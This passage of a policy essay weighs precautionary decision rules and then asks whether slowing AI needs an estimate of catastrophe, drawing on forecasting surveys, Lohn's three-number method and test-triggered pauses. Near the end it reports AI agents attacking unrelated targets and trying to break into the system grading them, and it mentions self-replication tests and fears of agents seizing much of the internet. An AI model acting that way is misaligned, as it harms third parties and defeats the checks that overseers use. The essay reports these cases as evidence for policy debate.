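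Maximin would rule out adding the iron even if it were almost harmless, at −0.01, because the worst case would be a dead lake plus a tiny bit of harm to animals. The same odd result holds for any precaution that does some harm and might fail. A moratorium can fail if a rival cheats, and its worst case is then the catastrophe plus the losses from delay, so maximin alone would rule it out. Gardiner's rule therefore supports a slowdown only if the slowdown can be relied on to prevent the disaster, and it is hard to rely on one that nobody can verify.

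Minimax regret does better here. If the catastrophe is −100 and the delay is −1, slowing down needlessly leads to a regret of 1, while failing to slow down when it would have worked leads to a regret of 99. But minimax regret requires numbers for how bad each outcome is, whereas maximin requires only a ranking.

A rough probability would settle the disagreement about the lake. With Hansson's values, adding iron is better on average if the first group of scientists is more than about 42% likely to be right. People who refuse to estimate that chance have to choose between two rules that give opposite answers, and neither rule includes a way to choose between them.

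### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein's best-known criticism of a strong precautionary principle is that it rules out every option, because regulation and inaction can both create risks to health or the environment. If any possible risk is enough to forbid a choice, the principle forbids building nuclear power stations, but it also forbids going without them if that means burning more coal.

He thinks people miss this because they look at only one risk at a time. They dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, they worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they assume that nature is benign. So a new drug's side effects alarm them, while deaths from an old disease seem normal.

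The lake example shows how easily the problem arises. The philosopher Martin Peterson once suggested ruling out any option that might lead to an outcome below some limit. If the limit is −15, the rule excludes adding iron but allows doing nothing. If the limit is −10, it excludes both options.

One reply to Sunstein is that he attacks a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. Most official texts require a serious threat, so trivial risks from taking precautions don't count. The agricultural economist Alan Randall adds that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of case studies, including one on asbestos, in which governments had ignored early warnings and many people were harmed. Steel looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation at all.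 In others the regulation was mild, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

This answers the claim that precaution usually does more harm than good, but not the logical point, because some precautions are dangerous. Steel admits this, and also denies that a minimum standard of evidence solves the problem, because the evidence that the precaution causes harm might meet that standard too.

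His own answer is a two-part requirement of proportionality. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution mustn't also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. To find a suitable version, people choose the harm they want to avoid, then the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't lead to a contradiction.

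Suppose an epidemic is killing thousands of people, and scientists can describe a plausible way in which a new vaccine might also kill thousands, though they have seen no sign of this. If a precautionary rule forbids anything that has a plausible mechanism for causing such harm, officials may neither release the vaccine nor hold it back. If they resolve this by requiring direct evidence of deaths, the rule counts against slowing down, because only the delay meets that standard.

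Delaying a gene-edited ornamental fish that might damage rivers does nobody serious harm, so a plausible mechanism for that damage is enough to justify restraint. If allowing only sterile fish would protect the rivers equally well, efficiency is a reason to prefer that to a total ban.

Steel's method seems the best reply to Sunstein, because it makes people count the dangers of restraint. However, the result depends heavily on which harm they choose to avoid. If that harm is human extinction, a million deaths caused by a delay don't count against the delay. The method prevents contradictions, but people can still disagree about what they most want to prevent.

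### Modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, covers trade in living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the exporter has to notify the importing country, which normally has 270 days to decide. The exporter can't treat the country's silence as consent.

The importing country has to base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. It can refuse on little evidence, because under Article 10(6), which the European Commission reprints, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm doesn't prevent a country from restricting the import. An exporter with new scientific information can ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within 90 days, but the country can refuse again.

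Sunstein lists the protocol among the strong versions, though its wording is quite weak, since it permits countries to refuse but never requires them to. It is strong in practice because silence does not count as consent, so nothing can proceed until a country agrees.

From late 1998 the EU approved no new genetically modified organisms for more than five years, although it never formally declared a moratorium. It resumed approvals in 2004, after passing new rules on labelling and tracing. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay by halting approvals, but the panel didn't decide whether the organisms were safe.

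Golden Rice illustrates Sunstein's objection. Scientists engineered it to help prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills young children. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court there revoked the permit until the developers could prove that the rice was safe. The court was responding to scientific uncertainty about the rice, but the harm from the deficiency is much less uncertain.

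### Geoengineering

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nagoya, Japan, and invited governments to prevent any geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. Geoengineering means large-scale attempts to alter the climate, such as adding iron to the sea or spraying reflective particles high in the air. The restraint is supposed to last until there is an adequate scientific basis for going ahead and people have properly considered the risks, including social and cultural ones.

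The threshold for restraint is very low, since almost anything that alters the climate *may* affect biodiversity. The burden of proof is effectively on whoever wants to go ahead. The restraint is meant to end when the science is adequate, but the members didn't say who decides that.

They did make an exception for small, controlled experiments that scientists need to gather specific data, once the possible impacts have been assessed. This is a sensible way round the problem of having to use a technology to learn about it, although they didn't define "small".

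The decision isn't legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2012 a private project put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off Canada, which is a member. In Mexico in 2022, an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide without asking permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. The convention's members reaffirmed their decision in 2024. The decision has probably helped to discourage governments and universities, but it couldn't stop small private groups.

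### Seabed mining

Parts of the deep Pacific floor are covered in potato-sized lumps of metal that take millions of years to form. Mining companies want the nickel and cobalt in them, but marine biologists worry about the animals that live on and around them, most of which have no scientific name yet. Researchers who returned to the site of a 1979 mining test 44 years later could still see the machine's tracks.

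In 2011, an international court advised that countries sponsoring seabed activities must take precautions if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Supporters of a moratorium rely on a similar standard and would put the burden of proof on the miners. They generally want no mining until scientists understand the risks and governments have rules that would protect the sea floor. Restraint has a drawback here too. The companies argue that metal from the seabed would replace metal from mines in rainforests, and Steel's method would require people to check whether that is true.

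Seabed mining is under no formal global moratorium, but unfinished regulations have held it back. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining in international waters, has spent years negotiating the rules for commercial contracts. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the authority two years to finish them. The authority missed the deadline in July 2023, and under the clause it must now consider an application even if the rules are incomplete. Delay therefore favours the miners, unlike under the Cartagena Protocol, where it favours restraint.

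By the end of 2025, about 40 of the International Seabed Authority's roughly 170 members had called for a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban on deep-sea mining. But the United States isn't a member. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 US law, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied within days. In January 2026 the US government let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and the firm submitted a larger application under the new procedure. Its US permit wouldn't depend on whether the authority's members agreed to a moratorium.

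## Whether restraint on AI needs an estimate of catastrophe

Precautionary rules let officials restrict a technology without saying how likely a disaster is, but the debate about AI is full of numbers. People in the field call theirs "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. They disagree about whether anyone needs such a number before slowing AI down, and there are at least five positions:

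- Costly restraint needs a credible estimate. Barnett and Bostrom reason this way, since on their calculations a delay makes sense only if it removes enough risk to outweigh the deaths it leads to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, also relies partly on estimates. It cites 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Amodei.
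- A plausible catastrophe is enough. Lifland and his colleagues want nobody to build AI that could end humanity until people know "with high confidence" how to do it safely. The burden then falls on whoever says that it's safe.
- Estimates are unusable, so governments should choose policies that are good at any level of risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view.
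- Restraint should follow a trigger, such as a harmful incident or a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued for tests, and Amodei appeals to an incident.
- Estimates are beside the point, because there are other good reasons for restraint. Sloan's argument about collective choice is one, and Grace's argument for practice is partly another.

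### The case against the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political principle that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation and shouldn't act on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". So if officials restrict AI because a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, the forecaster has to be able to explain the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can think of only three ways to do that, and they reject all of them.

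One way to estimate the risk of catastrophe is to count similar events in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, who form a "reference class". Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

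Another way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe is to use a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use physics to work out how often one large enough to destroy a civilisation should happen, even though nobody has observed one. There is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecast is a personal judgement, and the remaining reason to trust it is that the forecaster has been right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction. They also show that it is hard to tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates small risks. If two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the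 true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit affects only about 1% of the questions, and on those it worsens the average score by roughly 0.01 under a common scoring rule. The difference across all questions is about 0.0001, which would take on the order of 100 million questions to detect.

This objection is a good reason not to trust one person's estimate of 1% over another's one in a million. It is weaker against an estimate of 20%, because you can soon tell from a track record on ordinary questions whether a forecaster gives 20% to things that almost never happen. About ten of every 50 events given that probability should occur. The objection to high estimates has to be that forecasting skill may not carry over to such an unusual question.

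Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that forecasters might also have reasons to give estimates that are too low, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others.

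Their main evidence of disagreement is a 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, 169 people spent June to October forecasting catastrophes and trying to persuade one another. AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

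### Newer estimates

Researchers have continued to collect estimates of the risk. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The institute questioned a larger panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates generated by language models.

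| Who answered | What AI might cause | Median or group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | A catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | 5% (10% with one wording) |
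| "Concerned" group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| "Sceptical" group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | A catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | A catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or something similar | 10% |

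The disagreement remains. The language models agree with each other much more than people do, and the middle 90% of their estimates fall between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their estimates independently.

The wording of the question can also greatly change the estimate. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. AI researchers' answers were more consistent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of its 2023 question all produced medians of at least 5%. This consistency doesn't show that the researchers had a good basis for their answers.

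Two results bear on whether forecasters deserve any trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions after their answers became known, and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor had thought that anyone who used the numbers should use the superforecasters' lower ones, but these results don't support that preference. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that over nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society. So forecasters do change their answers to some questions about AI in response to new evidence, though these questions weren't about extinction.

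In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In 2024 they surveyed AI researchers and asked them to name their biggest worry. About 4% of those invited gave usable responses, 4,260 in all. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% job losses.

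This is consistent with the 5% from AI Impacts, because someone can think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But the answers support the fifth position to some extent, since most of what worries AI researchers is ordinary harm that governments could address without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

### When the number matters

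A government doesn't need to know the exact risk, only whether it is high enough to make a particular measure worthwhile. Barnett's ten-year pause, for example, would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 8.3 percentage points to benefit people alive today. A pause can't lower the risk by more than the total, so this one could benefit them if the risk is 20%, as the concerned group estimated, but not if it is 3%, as the 2022 experts estimated.

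If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths that Barnett assumed, the pause has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points. The experts' estimate of 3% is then high enough if the pause removes more than about a quarter of the risk, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is still too low. Someone who also counts future generations would require a much smaller reduction.

Now suppose that a drill lasting a few days is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01%. Every estimate in the table is higher than that, so nobody has to decide which one is right. The unreliability of the estimates is therefore mainly a problem for people who want a long and general pause, and for people who are sure that one would be a mistake.

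### Uncertainty on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay ended by describing restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader, who gave the best reply, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader supported policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought these policies should also help if it is high.

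Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the side that wants the government to restrict people has the heavier burden of proof. This works if the alternative imposes nothing on anybody. But a company that builds a possibly dangerous system exposes everyone else to the risk, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that the system is safe. Someone who thinks governments need a stronger justification than companies do may still accept the uneven burden, but it's harder to accept for people who would be exposed to the danger without being asked.

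Replacing numbers with words has a similar problem. An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, pointed out that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, though a vague one. The employee imagined someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if AI helped to shut down the US power grid for a day, which this person thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Nobody would have noticed the mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely", so numbers can be useful for checking someone's reasoning even when they aren't good enough to justify a law.

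Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that officials choosing a policy need to know how much it would change the risk, which can't be learned from p(doom). A pause that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% does far more good than one that cuts it from 10% to 9.9%. It's clear what happens if people do nothing about an asteroid, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them.

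Amodei makes the related complaint that it is fundamentally wrong to treat building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, and he believes the right choices can make that danger very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Even so, the complaint about dice seems right, and it is a reason to ask for two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without.

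The 2026 panel came closest to this by giving separate answers for slow and rapid progress. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress by 2030 is rapid rather than slow, and forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the difference of eight percentage points doesn't measure the benefit of a deliberate slowdown. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, perhaps because the technology turned out to be harder than people expected. If governments instead held back a technology that was ready to advance, the risk might return when they lifted the restrictions.

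### Lohn's die

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks much of the trouble comes from forcing two kinds of uncertainty into one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

There are three reasonable answers. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so if the hidden sides are similar, the *probability* is 1/3. Only two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is your ignorance. If you looked at the other three sides, all three answers would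 be the same.

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and

probability = C / (C + N).

For the die, the three numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Now consider two experts who both say that the probability of catastrophe is 25%.

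| Expert's view [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and to face a gamble with known odds. More research wouldn't help, so a decision-maker should just weigh the stakes. The second expert knows almost nothing and bases the same 25% on a tiny amount of evidence, three-quarters of which points away from disaster. In that case research could be extremely valuable, and so could waiting for it, if the downsides of delay aren't too large.

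The second expert's 25% is also very sensitive to new evidence. If evidence moved 0.006 from ignorance to certainty of no catastrophe, the probability would fall from 25% to 10%. In the first expert's view, moving the same amount from certainty of catastrophe to certainty of no catastrophe would lower the probability only to 24.4%. Officials who heard just "25%" from both experts would not know that one estimate might soon fall sharply.

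Lohn also shows that experts can seem to disagree more than they do. In earlier studies, some sceptical forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and some concerned ones put it at 25%. These could correspond to [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The first number, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, is the same in both, so the two groups would disagree only about the evidence against it, the second number. The studies didn't ask about the strength of the evidence, so nobody knows whether the forecasters meant this. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

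The method has problems, some of which Lohn admits. Experts would still be guessing, but at three numbers instead of one. The result also depends on how someone interprets the experts' answers and which rule they use to combine them. For example, two independent experts might be 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign it to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule.

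More importantly, Lohn's questions would make the disagreement clearer, but people would still have to settle it, because the method has no rule for choosing between belief and plausibility. For the second expert, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. People who demand evidence before they accept a restriction will look at the first number, and those who think a plausible catastrophe is enough will look at the second. Anyone who acted on plausibility alone would fear nearly everything unfamiliar, but relying only on belief would mean ignoring any danger that nobody has studied yet.

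### Policies for any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended looking for policies that would be good even if the risk were negligible. They described some in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify unusual restrictions on companies.

The new essay doesn't require a probability estimate to justify an intervention. It lists three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it acts on harms that people expect but nobody has demonstrated, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

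The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June had at least the last two features. It affected the maker and users of a model because somebody else might misuse it, and officials imposed it without new legislation. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has the first two, but Congress would have to pass it. By this test, the bill would need a strong justification, though perhaps not as strong as if a president had ordered the same thing.

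Narayanan and Kapoor favor what they call resilience over restrictions. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also protect people from criminals who don't use AI, so they could be worthwhile even if AI added no danger. They think restricting access to models gains at most a few months, because rivals and freely downloadable models catch up.

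That is a good argument for resilience, but it doesn't settle whether to add restraint. Even if governments had done all of this, someone would still have to decide whether the remaining danger justified slowing down, and a policy that is good at every level of risk may be far from enough when the risk is high. The point about rivals catching up is also much weaker if the slowdown is collective.

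*Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for policies that work in many scenarios, but recommends that governments build up the capacity to oversee AI. Its first stated assumption is that there is a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years. That phrase rules out very small probabilities, though it doesn't give a figure. A reader who thinks the chance is one in a billion has no reason to accept the recommendation.

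### Tests that trigger a pause

People can agree on restraint before they agree on the risk if they make the restraint depend on a trigger. In 2023 Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argued for conditional pauses, in which developers would keep going until a model reached a dangerous level on standard tests, then have to stop until they could show that the danger wouldn't materialise. The trigger might be a model completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability.

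Shah preferred this to an immediate pause because, as with a surgical pause, researchers would have more powerful models to study by the time the pause began, and nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. More people would support it too, since almost everyone can agree not to build a system that would be very dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is harmless should expect the pause never to be triggered, and so seems to lose nothing by agreeing to it.

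He also wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about AI wouldn't change his view of pausing, because that view depends on whether people do better with a pause than without one. This is the same point as asking for two estimates. But a pause that makes AI slightly safer can still be a bad idea if it delays medicines, so the size of the risk still matters.

A conditional pause also requires judgement about risk. Somebody has to choose 80% rather than 40%, which means deciding how much danger is acceptable at each level. Shah proposes setting the threshold so low that developers are very unlikely to miss the danger, though they would then stop for more false alarms.

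A pause that depends on a test may also fail to start when it should. Shah thought a simple unconditional pause would be harder to game, and in 2026 the models themselves became part of that problem. In July, according to Amodei, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the system that was grading them. A test is a poor trigger if the model can change its score. Lifland and his colleagues trust their cap on computing power for AI research more than a trigger based on a model's capabilities.

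### The Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down

Incidents don't depend on a test, and many people find them the most persuasive evidence because something has actually gone wrong. Amodei gave two reasons in September for changing his mind about the speed of AI. One was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents worked together to attack targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

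Amodei thinks that agents with the same faulty aims and greater abilities could cause a disaster, not that the incident itself was one. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over a large part of the world's internet-connected computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way, and it answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, since officials can point to it when they explain a restriction. But the step from minimal damage to hundreds of billions is a forecast that depends on how fast AI improves and whether companies fix the problem first. Amodei doesn't give a probability for it, but anyone who acts on the argument must still think it is likely enough to justify acting.

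For comparison, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would probably lead many countries to restrain AI even without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Waiting for one is a bad plan if the first serious incident could leave no chance to respond, though some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

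An incident can trigger restraint only if people find out about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Hugging Face attack exposed important limits in the EU's reporting rules, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret those rules in light of their purpose. A company that expects a pause to follow every report also has a reason not to report incidents.

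Gathering evidence also takes time. Before he called for slowing down, Amodei had recommended starting with laws that require companies to disclose more, so that lawmakers could later regulate with better information. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this naive given his own timeline, which put powerful AI only a year or two away. That seems a fair criticism of any plan that waits for a set condition to be met before anyone starts drafting the law.

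Governments don't seem to be waiting for an agreed estimate of catastrophic risk. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US issued its order against Anthropic's models. The order would have counted as such a restriction if the models had not already been released.

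### Public justification without a catastrophe

If governments must justify restraint to the people it restricts, they should have to do so even when their argument doesn't mention catastrophe. The practice argument is hard to justify this way because it relies on guesses about whether the world will need a later slowdown and how much practice would help. For AI, the first guess is about as hard to defend as p(doom), since much of the need comes from the same possible catastrophe. A company told to stop work could reject either guess. Someone who gives up on p(doom) because reasonable people dispute it therefore can't use practice as a less controversial reason for the same pause.

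A practice slowdown is easier to justify when it is less coercive. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and accept that companies might find them helpful. Anthropic doesn't have to prove its case to rivals before it waits 14 days to use a new model for research. Lifland and his colleagues welcome that wait partly because it gives the company practice with the technique. A government could also run a drill without ordering anyone to stop real work, and would then mainly have to justify the expense.

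The collective-choice argument doesn't need a forecast of disaster, because it rests on the value of self-government. But people can reasonably reject values as well as forecasts, and anyone who agrees with Mill would reject self-government as a reason to halt something harmless.

A vote answers part of this objection, because it gives a fair say to people who lose and addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about bypassing normal government. Towns already limit the height of buildings because residents like the view, and hardly anyone demands a risk assessment first. But a national halt to AI would need a stronger reason than a preference of that kind, because it could delay things that other people badly need.
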